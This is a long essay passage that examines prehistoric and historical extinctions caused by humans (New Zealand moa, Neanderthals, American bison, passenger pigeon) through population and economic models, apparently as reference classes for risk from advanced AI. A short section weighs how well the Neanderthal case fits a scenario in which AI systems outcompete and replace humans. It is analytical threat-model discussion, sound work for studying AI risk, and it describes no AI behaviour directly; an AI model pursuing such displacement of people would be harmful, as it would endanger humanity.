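In *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa*, Holdaway, Allentoft and colleagues (2014) used genetic evidence about the number of founding settlers to estimate how far the population could have grown before the moa disappeared. They concluded that New Zealand had no more than 2,000 people, about one for every 100 square kilometres, when moa died out in the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. The extinction took less than 150 years.

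Moa bred so slowly that even a small human population was enough to wipe them out. Perry and colleagues used the same kind of population model as Surovell's camel simulation, with a starting population of 60,000 moa, room for 120,000, and a maximum growth rate of 0.5 percent a year, compared with 14 percent for the camel. Such a population can grow by at most 0.005 × 120,000 / 4, or 150 birds a year across the entire country.

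Earlier researchers had assumed that every 10 to 20 people ate one moa a week, or 2.6 to 5.2 birds per person per year. At those rates, 100 founders would have killed 260 to 520 birds a year, so they would have been overhunting from the start. Suppose the human population then grew by 1 percent a year. At the lower hunting rate, running the model year by year leaves about half the moa alive after 100 years and none after about 140, when there are still only about 400 people. At the higher rate, the moa are gone in about 85 years.

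The number of moa is the least certain figure. Perry and colleagues' central estimate was about 58,000, with a plausible range of roughly 9,000 to 167,000. They found that doubling either the starting population or the growth rate would not have saved the birds. A catch of about five per person per year would still have driven them extinct within 190 years.

### Hunting, egg-taking and fire

The model includes only birds that people killed, but people also took eggs. Moa eggshell is common in the settlers' rubbish heaps, and DNA from the bones suggests that hunters targeted males sitting on nests. When they killed a nesting male, its eggs probably died too. In some species females may have outnumbered males by as much as three to one, which would have made each male harder to replace.

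The settlers also burned large areas of forest soon after they arrived. According to Archaeology Magazine's *No Moa*, an earlier model by Holdaway and Jacomb had the moa dying out within 160 years with 100 settlers and no habitat loss, and in 50 years with 200 settlers and habitat loss. Both versions left out egg-taking. Fire could therefore have hastened the extinction, but it wasn't necessary for it.

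Holdaway and colleagues attribute the moa's extinction to both hunting and habitat destruction. Perry and colleagues consider hunting the main cause. Much suitable habitat remained when Europeans settled, and few moa species lived only in forest. The most direct evidence comes from the Dart River valley, where moa vanished quickly although nobody had cleared the forest. Hunting and habitat destruction usually occurred together, so the valley helps distinguish their effects, but one valley can't settle the question for the whole country.

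Fire may have mattered more on other islands. The Zoological Society of London's *Catastrophic mass extinction of birds in Pacific Islands followed* (2013) notes that small, dry islands lost more species because people could deforest them more easily and birds had fewer places to hide from hunters.

### Rats, pigs and dogs

Polynesian voyagers carried pigs, dogs, chickens and Pacific rats to many of the islands they settled. The first settlers of New Zealand brought dogs and rats. Chickens came only with Europeans, according to *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens*.

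Rats, pigs and dogs were a new kind of danger to these birds. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and the main predator of moa was Haast's eagle, which had a wingspan of about three metres. *Ancient DNA Provides New Insights into the Evolutionary History* describes wounds from eagle strikes on the skeletons of moa weighing up to 200 kg. Birds that had evolved to avoid attacks from the air had no defence against an animal that found their nests by smell. Many nested on the ground, where rats could eat the eggs and chicks and pigs could root up the nests. Many had also lost the ability to fly, so dogs could run down the adults.

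The species that died out give some idea of how much harm these predators did. Perry and colleagues report that the birds most at risk in eastern Polynesia were large species, which people hunted, and small ground-dwelling species, which were exposed to introduced mammals. New Zealand also lost three species of frog and at least one reptile before Europeans settled there, and people are unlikely to have hunted the frogs for food. In *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that introduced rats and mice do less damage on islands with native rodents, probably because the birds there had already adapted to nest raids.

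The damage done by rats can rarely be separated from the damage done by hunters, because the two arrived together. The kākāpō, a flightless parrot that survives in small numbers, lost much of its range after Polynesian settlement, especially on the North Island. *Full Mitogenomes in the Critically Endangered Kākāpō* attributes this loss to both hunting and introduced predators.

The settlers could have stopped killing moa at any time, but they did not direct the rats, and once rats were breeding in the forest, the settlers could not have stopped them from eating eggs. Even a few people could cause this damage, because a single boat could bring enough rats to colonise an island, and the rats would then spread without help.

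Other extinctions followed that no one intended and that involved no new predator. Haast's eagle, for example, disappeared soon after the moa, probably because it had lost its main prey.

### Estimating the birds that no one has found

The moa were only a small part of the losses in the Pacific. People settled Tonga nearly 3,000 years ago, and a giant iguana and several large ground birds disappeared so soon afterward that radiocarbon dating cannot separate their extinction from human arrival. Perry and colleagues point out that extinction was not always so quick, since people seem to have lived beside large animals in Madagascar for a long time.

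Many island birds probably died out without leaving a bone that anyone has found. Duncan, Boyer and Blackburn (2013), in *Magnitude and variation of prehistoric bird extinctions in the Pacific*, estimated their number by adapting a method that ecologists use to count living animals. Archaeology Magazine's *Human Migration Wiped Out Pacific Bird Species* (2013) reports Duncan's explanation that the share of living species missing from the fossil record indicates what share of extinct species is missing. If an island has 20 living species and researchers have found old bones of 10 of them, they are finding about half the species that lived there. If they have also found 15 extinct species, the true number is probably near 30.

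Duncan and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this reasoning to 41 islands, leaving out perching birds, the large group that includes finches and crows. They counted each species on each island as a separate population and found that about two-thirds of these populations had died out between the arrival of the first people and the arrival of Europeans. They extended the result to the rest of the Pacific and estimated that 983 species had gone extinct, with a range of 731 to 1,332. Flightless species were over 30 times more likely to disappear than those that could fly.

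The method assumes that extinct and surviving birds are about equally easy to find as fossils, once researchers allow for known differences between species. If the extinct birds were easier to find, perhaps because people left many of their bones in rubbish heaps, the estimate is too high.

Cooke and colleagues instead used research effort, which they measured by counting the scientific papers on fossils from each of 69 archipelagos. Archipelagos with more papers generally had more known bird extinctions. The researchers estimated how many extinct species would be known from each archipelago if it had been studied as thoroughly as New Zealand, after allowing for differences in size, climate, isolation and when people arrived. New Zealand was the natural benchmark because it is the only place where researchers believe they have identified virtually every bird species that lived there before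 people came. They capped each estimate at the number of species that a comparable area of continent could support, to rule out absurd results.

Researchers concluded that about 1,430 bird species, or one in nine, had died out worldwide in the past 126,000 years, and that 55 percent of these remained undiscovered. The Pacific accounted for 875, of which 554 were undiscovered. The extinction rate peaked at about 80 times the natural rate around 1300, when people were settling New Zealand and other islands of the eastern Pacific.

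These totals depend heavily on the choice of model. Cooke and colleagues' model accounted for only 42 percent of the variation in known extinctions when they tested it on archipelagos it had not been fitted to. They rejected another standard model because nearly a quarter of its estimates exceeded 1,000 undiscovered species for a single archipelago. Their figure for the Pacific is lower than Duncan and colleagues', even though it includes perching birds. Still, the ranges overlap, and both studies imply that people eliminated many hundreds of species that no scientist has described. A base rate calculated only from extinctions since 1500 would leave out the most intense wave of bird extinctions found so far.

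### What the settlers wanted and what they noticed

People killed moa mainly for meat and also made tools from them. Nothing suggests that they wanted to wipe out the birds, and they had good reason to preserve them. *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens* describes how birds and seals that were easy to hunt helped the early population grow. Once that supply had shrunk, food was limited for centuries, warfare increased and people built fortified villages. The settlers depended on the animals they were destroying, so they are a poor analogy for an agent that has no use for its victims.

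Māori oral tradition provides rare evidence of what people knew about an extinction before written records. Wehi, Cox and colleagues studied 657 ancestral sayings about animals in *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis* (2018). One of the researchers, a Māori linguist, assigned each saying to one of five periods based on its language and the people and events it mentioned. In a blind test on 200 sentences from speakers born around the 1870s and speakers recorded in 2015, he placed 81 percent correctly. This supports his judgement but doesn't directly test his dating of much older sayings.

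Moa appear in nearly a tenth of the Māori sayings that mention birds. Early examples describe their habits, such as their enormous appetite. "Dead as the moa" probably dates from between 1500 and 1650, after the last birds had died. Māori therefore knew that the moa were gone and talked about it, but the sayings do not show whether anyone foresaw the extinction. People living near Wairau Bar could have watched the local moa disappear within a lifetime, but moa survived elsewhere for some decades. Most of the other large birds that died out before Europeans came do not appear in the sayings, and even their Māori names are lost.

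In the 19th century, as European colonisation advanced, Māori began to compare their own fate to the moa's in several sayings, including "The Māori will become extinct like the moa." People who used these sayings drew much the same lesson from the moa as proponents of the second-species argument draw from extinct animals in general, except that the stronger newcomers Māori feared were other people.

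None of the animal sayings sets out rules for limiting a catch, but Wehi and colleagues warn that such short sayings may be a poor place to look for them. Māori have harvested sooty shearwaters, a seabird, for several centuries under rules passed down through generations, so Māori hunters could evidently conserve a species. It is unknown whether the loss of the moa taught them to do so.

At most 2,000 people hunted moa. They lived in small family groups, and DNA from butchery sites suggests that each group hunted fairly close to home. No single group could have saved the moa by holding back. A ruler of the whole country probably would not have saved them either, because the birds bred so slowly. A sustainable catch of 150 birds a year would have provided one moa for every 13 people in a population of 2,000. Sparing 200 birds would have added at most one more bird by the following year. A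 ruler who cared only about meat would have done better to eat the flock and move on to other food. Saving the moa would have required someone who valued them for another reason or planned many generations ahead. Competition between groups probably sped up the extinction without being its main cause.

The settlers' advantage came partly from the animals they brought and partly from knowledge built up over generations, such as how to navigate the open ocean, make fire and organise a hunt. The birds' vulnerability mattered at least as much. *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands* (Lemoine, Sayol and Faurby, 2026) compared 426 bird species that died out before 1500 with more than 10,000 that did not. Large size and, on islands, flightlessness made extinction more likely, but relative brain size did not predict which species died out. The brain-size result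 is tentative because measurements existed for only about 4 percent of the extinct species, and the researchers had to estimate the rest from close relatives.

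## The Neanderthals

Neanderthals came close to *Homo sapiens* in intelligence, unlike the mammoths and moa that people hunted. They made tools, hunted large animals together and had children with modern humans. They lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago, and disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. This is the only well-studied case in which people replaced a species with abilities and needs so similar to their own.

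### Contact and interbreeding

Modern humans reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago and shared the continent with Neanderthals for at least 5,000 years. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) dates interbreeding between the two groups using DNA from six people who lived at Ranis in Germany about 45,000 years ago and one from Zlatý kůň in Czechia. A child with one Neanderthal parent inherits whole Neanderthal chromosomes. Each later generation breaks them into shorter stretches, so the length of the stretches shows how long ago the mixing took place. It happened 56 to 98 generations before the people at Ranis and Zlatý kůň lived. At 29 years per generation, and given radiocarbon dates for the bones, that was 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. All people of non-African descent have this mixing in their ancestry, which is 2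 to 3 percent Neanderthal.

Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, recovered DNA from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. Including earlier work, geneticists now have DNA from the cell nucleus of 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and they have found no recent modern human ancestor for any of them. Recent mixing should have left several stretches of modern human DNA longer than 1 centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance, but the longest candidate measured 0.41. That stretch may be a trace of much older contact. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains* (2026) describes DNA that passed from early modern humans to Neanderthals about 200,000 years ago.

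Gene flow from Neanderthals into modern humans is easier to detect than the reverse. All 13 known genomes of modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago show Neanderthal ancestry, and four of these people had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest that children of mixed couples may have grown up mainly in modern human groups, or that mixing happened early and in few places. In Belgium the two groups may never have met, since dates for bone tools there suggest that Neanderthals had disappeared before modern humans arrived.

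### Absorption by interbreeding

If modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals, the Neanderthals did not die out in the usual sense. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) calculates how fast this could happen. The model has many small Neanderthal tribes of constant size. Every 50 to 150 years, modern humans replace some of each tribe's members. Everyone then mates at random, and neither group has any advantage. If newcomers make up a fraction *x* of the tribe each time, the share of Neanderthal gene variants left after *j* rounds is (1 − *x*)^*j*.

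If newcomers join the tribe once a century and make up 5 percent of it each time, the Neanderthal share falls to 36 percent after 2,000 years and to half a percent after about 10,300. Amadei and colleagues found that fractions between 0.8 and 8 percent lead to almost complete replacement in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

The result depends on one-way migration from a population so large that it never runs out, and on a long period of contact. Ten thousand years is longer than the roughly 7,000 years for which Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in north-western Europe. The model also implies that Neanderthals were heavily mixed well before they disappeared. In the example, they would have been nearly two-thirds modern human after 2,000 years, but the 16 late Neanderthals had nothing close to that much modern human ancestry. Amadei and colleagues, writing before the Belgian results, recognised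 the conflict with the genomes then available and proposed that anyone still identifiable as a Neanderthal at that date came from a rare, isolated tribe. This is hard to believe because all 16 would have to be such exceptions.

Other evidence suggests that interbreeding was limited. In *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026) compared simulated migrations with the DNA of 715 prehistoric Europeans, whose Neanderthal ancestry rises from south-east to north-west. Strong reproductive isolation between Neanderthals and modern humans helped to produce that pattern. Absorption into the modern human population was probably a small part of the Neanderthals' disappearance.

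### Small numbers

Neanderthals were never common. *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe* (Nikulina, Zapolska and colleagues, 2025) cites a very rough estimate of 5,000 to 70,000 individuals. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (2019), Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues asked whether a population that small could have died out even if it had no competitors and was not inferior in any way. They gave their simulated Neanderthals birth and death rates based on those of recent hunter-gatherers, started with populations of 50 to 5,000, and ran each setting ten times for 10,000 years.

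The simulations included inbreeding, random variation in births and deaths, and Allee effects, which are difficulties in breeding when a population is small, such as finding a mate. Inbreeding alone endangered only populations of 50. Allee effects were much more dangerous. In the model, the share of women who give birth each year is 0.33 × *N*/(*N* + *A*), where *N* is the population size and *A* is the strength of the Allee effect. Without any Allee effect, each woman has a child every three years. For a population of 1,000, an *A* of 301 lengthens the gap to about four years, and all ten simulated populations died out. Average gaps among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so a four-year gap would not be unusual.

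The model's weak point is the parameter *A*, which nobody has measured for Neanderthals or modern humans. Vaesen and colleagues looked for values that caused extinction, then argued that the resulting gaps between births were realistic. But hunter-gatherers have lived with four-year gaps, which cause extinction only when combined with the model's death rates.

Neanderthal populations had been small for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had died out by chance just as modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans may have settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from one another, which would have hastened the extinction even without competition for food.

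The newer DNA evidence counts against genetic decline. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no build-up of harmful mutations over time, and their best-preserved genome, from Goyet in Belgium, shows no recent inbreeding. These findings do not rule out Allee effects, in which individuals survive or reproduce less well when their population is small. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (2021) treats demography as the main cause of the disappearance. Currie and Meneganzin (2022), in *Not by demography alone*, object that demography cannot be a separate explanation because it is linked to competition and the environment. A population may have died out through a shortage of births that had another cause.

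### Climate

Neanderthals disappeared while the climate was swinging abruptly between cold and mild. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* (2024) estimates how much land had a climate that suited them, assuming that climate limited where they could live. The area shrank over successive cycles and reached a minimum of 2.7 million square kilometres about 31,000 years ago. Around the time of the extinction, however, it was about as large as it had been 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and Neanderthals survived all three of those periods.

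*Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal* (2025) describes a simulation of Neanderthals and modern humans in Europe between 55,000 and 30,000 years ago. The simulation uses estimates of plant growth, the mass of plant-eating animals and pressure from other predators, all derived from past climate. Changes in the number of people the land could feed affected where each population lived but did not explain the Neanderthals' extinction across the continent. The arrival of modern humans made that extinction more likely even when they had no advantage. The stability of both populations depended mainly on how well their groups stayed connected.

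### Competition for food and territory

*Living on the edge* (Degioanni et al., 2019) calls competition for food the most commonly accepted explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. This explanation relies on the principle of competitive exclusion. If two populations live on the same limited food supply, the one that is slightly better at turning food into surviving children will eventually replace the other.

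Suppose a region can feed 10,000 people, and at first 9,900 are Neanderthals and 100 are modern humans. For every 100 children that a group of Neanderthals raises to adulthood, a group of modern humans of the same size raises 104. The food supply keeps the total at 10,000. The ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals then grows by 4 percent in each generation of 29 years:

| Year | Modern humans | Neanderthals |
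|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 1,450 | 670 | 9,330 |
| 2,900 | 3,380 | 6,620 |
| 3,400 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 4,350 | 7,840 | 2,160 |
| 5,800 | 9,630 | 370 |
| 6,800 | 9,900 | 100 |

In this scenario nobody fights, and no generation of Neanderthals is more than 4 percent smaller than the one before. The last hundred could easily disappear through bad luck of the kind Vaesen and colleagues simulated. With an advantage of 1 percent instead of 4, the same change would take about 27,000 years, far longer than Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe.

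Exclusion also requires that the two populations need the same resources. If Neanderthals could have lived on food that modern humans ignored, a smaller population of them could have survived indefinitely. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (2008) and concluded that the two populations had used similar environments.

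The climate scientist Axel Timmermann built the most detailed model of competition between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), he simulated both populations as they spread across Eurasia, ate the same food and occasionally interbred. He based the settings on climate models and on genetic and demographic data. He could switch abrupt climate change, interbreeding and competition on or off and compare the results with the fossil and archaeological record. Abrupt climate change mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but was not a major cause of the extinction overall. The simulation produced a realistic extinction only when *Homo sapiens* was considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

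Timmermann assumed that advantage and adjusted it until the outcome looked right, and his model does not specify where it came from. The IBS Center for Climate Physics, which he directs, mentions better hunting techniques, resistance to disease and higher fertility as possible sources. In the 2025 simulation of connected groups, modern humans raised the risk of extinction without an advantage, which weakens the claim that one was necessary.

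Modern humans probably caused the Neanderthals' extinction, since Neanderthals had survived low populations and bad climates many times before. It is much less certain how humans caused it.

### Evidence of killing

There is little evidence that modern humans killed Neanderthals in an organised way. *Q&A: Where did the Neanderthals go?* (2017) lists direct warfare as one of several hypotheses, but archaeologists have found no site where modern humans massacred Neanderthals. The remains most suggestive of violence are from Goyet, where somebody butchered and ate several Neanderthals. Those with usable DNA were unrelated women or girls and two young boys, and chemical traces in the bones show that the group came from elsewhere. They could have been killed in an attack on outsiders, but any attackers are unidentified and may well have been other Neanderthals. Occasional killings would leave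 few traces, so violence may have contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance in some places.

### How well the case fits AI

Zach Freitas-Groff collected historical reference classes for the risk from advanced AI, and a commenter objected that he had left out the best one. The commenter argued that humans facing AI are more like Neanderthals facing *Homo sapiens* than like mammoths facing hunters, because AI systems may compete with people for resources more than people competed with elephants. Freitas-Groff basically agreed, but replied that the base rate was too unclear to be useful. He estimated that *Homo sapiens* may have caused the extinction of about one of the 18 or so species in the genus *Homo*, roughly in line with his estimate for species in general. He did not count absorption by interbreeding as extinction.

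The choice of 18 as the denominator makes a large difference. As Freitas-Groff noted, most of those species died out long before the Ice Age mammals did, and many never met *Homo sapiens*. Timmermann notes that modern humans are the only survivors of a group that also included Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo erectus* during the last ice age. Counting only these species gives a disappearance rate of 100 percent, but there are very few cases and no proof that modern humans were responsible for each one. The evidence fits almost any number between those two, which supports Freitas-Groff's decision to leave it out.

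The resemblance is still informative because it shows that one group can replace another with little hostility. Modern humans wanted food, shelter and places to live, and nothing suggests that they set out to exterminate anyone. They even had children with Neanderthals. If the decline was as slow as in the example, nobody could have noticed it across a continent, though a band might have known that the people in the next valley were gone.

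Many small groups of modern humans took part in the Neanderthals' extinction. Sümer and colleagues estimate that the population at Ranis and Zlatý kůň had a few hundred breeding members. One such group could not have saved the Neanderthals by moving away, so the extinction meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk. A single ruler of all modern humans could have reserved some regions for Neanderthals, but giving up that land would have been a much greater sacrifice than sparing a few camels. A ruler who cared only about feeding more people would have settled those regions too, so rivalry between modern human groups explains little of the extinction.

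Nobody has shown that superior cognition decided the outcome between Neanderthals and modern humans, although the second-species argument would be stronger if it had. Nikulina and colleagues found that Neanderthals altered the vegetation around their camps over areas about as large as those that modern hunter-gatherers affected more than 100,000 years later. Early modern humans in Europe were vulnerable too. The people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň left no known descendants, and other modern humans eventually replaced them. Modern humans as a whole may have prevailed because they had a larger population elsewhere to replace the groups that failed.

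## The American bison and the passenger pigeon

American bison survived the extinctions at the end of the last ice age. Between 25 and 30 million were alive in the sixteenth century, but by the late 1880s fewer than 100 wild bison remained on the US Great Plains. The people who killed them left diaries, price lists and customs records, so their motives are much clearer than those of the people who hunted mammoths or moa. A few bison survived and the species recovered, but the passenger pigeon, which Americans hunted for money in the same decades, went extinct.

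### A new use for bison hides

*Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor 2011) divides the bison's decline into two parts. Settlers took more than a century to remove the herds east of the Mississippi, by farming the land and hunting for food. The 10 to 15 million bison left on the Great Plains disappeared in little more than ten years after 1870. Farms covered less than 1 percent of the Plains in 1860, so habitat loss can't explain the second part.

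Before 1870, hunters sold bison meat, which spoiled quickly, and robes made from the animals' thick winter coats. A hide taken in summer, or from the southern herd, was almost worthless because no tanner could turn it into leather cheaply. Tanners in England and Germany solved that problem in 1870 or 1871. According to a London *Times* report from August 1872, New York merchants had first tried American tanners, who could not soften the hides. The merchants then shipped several bales to England, where buyers ordered 10,000 more. Manufacturers used the leather for boot soles and the belts that drove factory machinery.

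Hide hunting paid far better than other work. A crew of four (a shooter, two skinners and a cook) could kill 60 bison a day. At $3 a hide, 25 days of hunting brought in $4,500, while the four men could have earned about $200 a month between them in other jobs.

The glut of bison hides barely lowered their price, because bison leather competed with cattle leather in a very large world market. Even in the peak year of 1875, bison accounted for only 3 or 4 percent of the world's hide exports. Taylor estimates that hunters received about $2.81 a hide in 1871 and $2.74 in 1875. Normally the price would have fallen enough to make many hunters quit. The size of the world market also kept the price from rising later to signal that bison were running out.

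These estimates rely partly on a general index of leather prices, so they would not show a fall in the price of bison hides alone. The most direct evidence covers 36 months between 1878 and 1880, when the price of bison leather closely followed the prices of other leathers. By then hunters had already killed most of the southern herd.

Nobody counted the dead animals. Colonel Richard Irving Dodge produced the best-known early estimate by asking three railways how many hides they had carried. Only one replied. Dodge tripled its figures to cover the other two, then allowed for animals that hunters wounded and lost, or whose hides they ruined:

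| Year | Hides on one railway | Estimate for three railways | Animals killed per hide shipped | Estimated kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1872 | 165,721 | 497,000 | 3 | 1.49 million |
| 1873 | 251,443 | 754,000 | 2 | 1.51 million |
| 1874 | 42,289 | 127,000 | 1.25 | 0.16 million |

Taylor assumes that the Plains could support 15 million bison and that a small herd could grow by 20 percent a year. On those assumptions, the bison across the whole Plains could replace at most 750,000 animals a year (0.2 × 15 million / 4). By Dodge's figures, hunters on the southern Plains alone killed about twice that number in each of 1872 and 1873. They kept hunting there until 1879, then moved north, where they had destroyed most of the northern herd by 1883.

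### Testing the explanation against trade records

Taylor argues that the slaughter required the new tanning method, a price that hardly responded to supply, and herds that anyone could hunt. If European demand was responsible, large numbers of bison hides should have crossed the Atlantic from about 1871. American customs records do not list bison hides separately, so Taylor had to find a way to distinguish them from cattle hides.

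The first method divides the value of all hide exports by the price to get the number of hides. Taylor assumed that all the hides exported in 1870 and 1886 came from cattle, because the bison trade had not yet begun in 1870 and was over by 1886. Exports amounted to 1 percent of the hides from slaughtered cattle in 1870 and 1.7 percent in 1886. Taylor assumed that this share rose steadily in between, and counted any exports above it as bison. This gives almost six million bison hides, about five million of them from the southern herd, and implies a total kill of nearly nine million animals. The estimate drops close to zero in 1880, between the southern and northern hunts, although the method does not assume a gap there.

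A temporary surge in exports of cattle hides would look the same, so Taylor ran a second test with import records from Britain, France and Canada for 1866 to 1887. If European manufacturers had needed more leather, they would have bought more hides from every country, and the American share would have changed little. If American ranchers had produced more cattle hides, the American share should have risen in Canada too. There is no evidence that Canadian firms could tan bison hides commercially.

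During the southern slaughter, the American share of raw hides imported by Britain and France rose by 4.8 percentage points, from a normal level of about half a percent. Canada had no similar surge, but it is an imperfect comparison because it already bought more than 90 percent of its imported hides from the United States, which left little room for an increase. The European increase during the northern slaughter was about one point, small enough to be due to chance. Taylor calls the case "largely circumstantial", but two methods using different data agree on the timing and rough size of the trade.

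Tanning explains the speed of the slaughter better than it explains the loss of the herds. By 1879, before American hide hunters moved north, Métis hunters (people of mixed Indigenous and European descent) and First Nations hunters in Canada had wiped out a smaller herd for its robes and meat. Much of the meat went into pemmican, a long-lasting mixture of meat, fat and dried fruit that the Hudson's Bay Company bought for its fur traders. A lack of railways had not been holding back the hunt either, since the Union Pacific had crossed bison country by 1867, several years before the slaughter began.

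### Whether the US Army sought the slaughter

Some historians believe that the US Army had the bison destroyed to starve the Plains peoples into surrender. David Smits argued in 1994 that commanders passed this policy down in secret orders. Taylor replies that nobody has found such orders, and that in the incidents Smits collected, soldiers killed tens or hundreds of animals at a time, while millions died in all.

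There is much stronger evidence that officials welcomed the slaughter and chose not to stop it. Columbus Delano, President Grant's Secretary of the Interior, wrote in 1873 that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because it would push the Plains peoples into farming. He refused to keep hide hunters out of Sioux land. Generals Sherman, Sheridan and Custer expressed similar views. In 1874 Congress passed a bill that would have allowed only Native hunters to kill female bison on federal land, but Grant let it lapse unsigned. The Army also aided the northern slaughter by defeating the Sioux, because hide hunters could not work there safely until then.

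The two explanations are compatible. Hunters did most of the killing to earn hide buyers' money, while some officials wanted the herds gone to control people, which comes close to intent to exterminate. Taylor allows that ignorance may also have slowed the government, which was dealing with a financial panic and the aftermath of the Civil War. Policing a huge, thinly settled region would have been difficult, but officials could have taxed the hides at the ports.

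### Why hunters did not hold back

Anyone with a rifle could hunt the Plains herds, a situation economists call open access. The law provided no reward for leaving an animal alive. The legal scholar Johnston explains that under the rule of capture, a person comes to own a wild animal by catching or killing it.

Suppose a hunter can either sell a hide for $3 today or spare the animal. In a small, growing herd, one bison becomes 1.2 bison by next year, worth $3.60. A hunter with exclusive rights to the herd gains 20 percent by waiting. But if 1,000 equally skilled crews hunt the same herd, a crew that waits can expect only a thousandth of the $3.60, or about a third of a cent. Each crew does better by shooting now, even if all of them would be richer if the herd were preserved.

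Clark (2013), in *Mathematics and Resource Management*, explains when such hunting stops, using a model of fisheries that the economist H. Scott Gordon published in 1954. Let *x* be the size of the population, *E* the amount of hunting (here, the number of crews), *p* the price of an animal, *c* the cost of running a crew and *q* the fraction of the population that one crew catches. Then:

- Catch = *q* × *x* × *E*
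- Profit = *p* × *q* × *x* × *E* − *c* × *E*

Hunters keep arriving as long as hunting is profitable, and profit reaches zero when *x* = *c*/(*p* × *q*). A higher price or a lower cost therefore leaves fewer animals alive. The crew described earlier costs $200 a month and earns $4,500 when bison are plentiful. If its catch falls in proportion to the herd, it breaks even when the herd is down to 200/4,500, or 4.4 percent, of its original size. A herd of ten million would shrink to about 440,000.

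Far fewer actually survived. Including the cost of ammunition and wagons would widen the gap, because crews would have quit sooner. A more likely explanation is that bison live in groups, so a crew that found one of the last herds could still kill many animals in a day. Scarcity also gave people a new reason to hunt the survivors by raising the price of robes and mounted trophies, though not of hides.

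The economist Vernon Smith had applied similar reasoning to the Ice Age in *The primitive hunter culture, Pleistocene extinction, and the rise of agriculture* (1975), which compares free-access hunting with the hunting that would have been best for society. Mammoths, camels and other large herd animals were easy to hunt, valuable once dead, and slow to breed. Nobody owned them while they were alive, so hunters had little reason to avoid waste, which could explain sites where they killed more animals than they used. The bison hunt makes this explanation more plausible, because Dodge estimated that five animals died for every hide shipped in 1871, when bison were still plentiful.

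Smith's model is less convincing if Ice Age bands kept outsiders away from their hunting grounds, because a band could then have benefited from its own restraint. People can also manage a shared herd without private owners. Taylor cites the economist Dean Lueck's suggestion that Plains peoples managed bison this way until pressure from soldiers and settlers broke down their arrangements.

### The passenger pigeon

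Passenger pigeons lived in the forests of eastern North America and were probably the most numerous birds on the continent. Common estimates of their original number range from three to five billion. They nested in colonies that could cover many square miles. In the second half of the nineteenth century, news of each large nesting spread by telegraph, and railways carried professional hunters to the site and barrels of dead birds back to the cities. Hunters shot and netted the adults and took the young from their nests, while loggers and farmers cleared the forests the birds depended on.

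The last very large passenger pigeon nesting took place in Michigan in 1878. The wild birds were gone by the early 1900s, and the last captive one, Martha, died at the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

Gordon's model predicts that some pigeons should have survived once hunting no longer paid. They may have died out anyway because they relied on enormous numbers to find food and overwhelm predators, so small flocks may have bred poorly. This would be an Allee effect, like those Vaesen and colleagues simulated for Neanderthals. Colonies were also noisy and conspicuous, so hunters could find them cheaply even when few remained.

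Private ownership did little to protect the pigeon. A rancher could fence in a few bison and breed them, but nobody could control a flock that ranged over half a continent.

### When a single owner would choose extinction

Putting one owner in charge of the whole population removes the open access that can cause overhunting, but it may not prevent extinction. In 1973 Colin Clark, the mathematician who later wrote the account of Gordon's model, showed that an owner who cares only about profit may do best by killing every animal and investing the money. Such an owner treats living animals as an investment and compares their growth with the return available elsewhere, known as the discount rate.

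The result requires that the owner make a profit even on the last animals and that money grow sufficiently faster than the herd. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, quotes the exact threshold from Clark's *The Economics of Overexploitation*: extinction follows whenever the discount rate is more than twice the population's maximum growth rate (δ > 2*r*).

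The factor of two arises because sparing an animal can pay in two ways. The animal breeds, which adds at most *r* a year to the return from waiting. It also makes the herd larger, so later animals are cheaper to find. If catching costs fall at a steady or slowing rate as the herd grows, the profit per animal can rise no faster, in percentage terms, than the herd, which also grows by at most *r* a year. The total return from waiting is therefore at most 2*r*. If the last animal costs no more to catch than the first, only the breeding matters, and any discount rate above *r* is enough.

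Suppose a population of slow-breeding whales has a maximum growth rate of 2 percent and lives in waters that can support 100,000. The owner has 50,000 whales, makes a profit of $10,000 on each, and can earn 5 percent on other investments. Since 5 percent is more than twice 2 percent, Clark's condition holds.

- **Keeping the herd:** it produces a surplus of 0.02 × 100,000 / 4, or 500 whales a year, worth $5 million a year.
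- **Killing every whale:** this brings in $500 million, which earns $25 million a year in interest.

Keeping even a smaller herd is less profitable than killing it. A thousand whales would produce about 20 more each year, worth $200,000, while the $10 million from killing them would earn $500,000 a year if invested.

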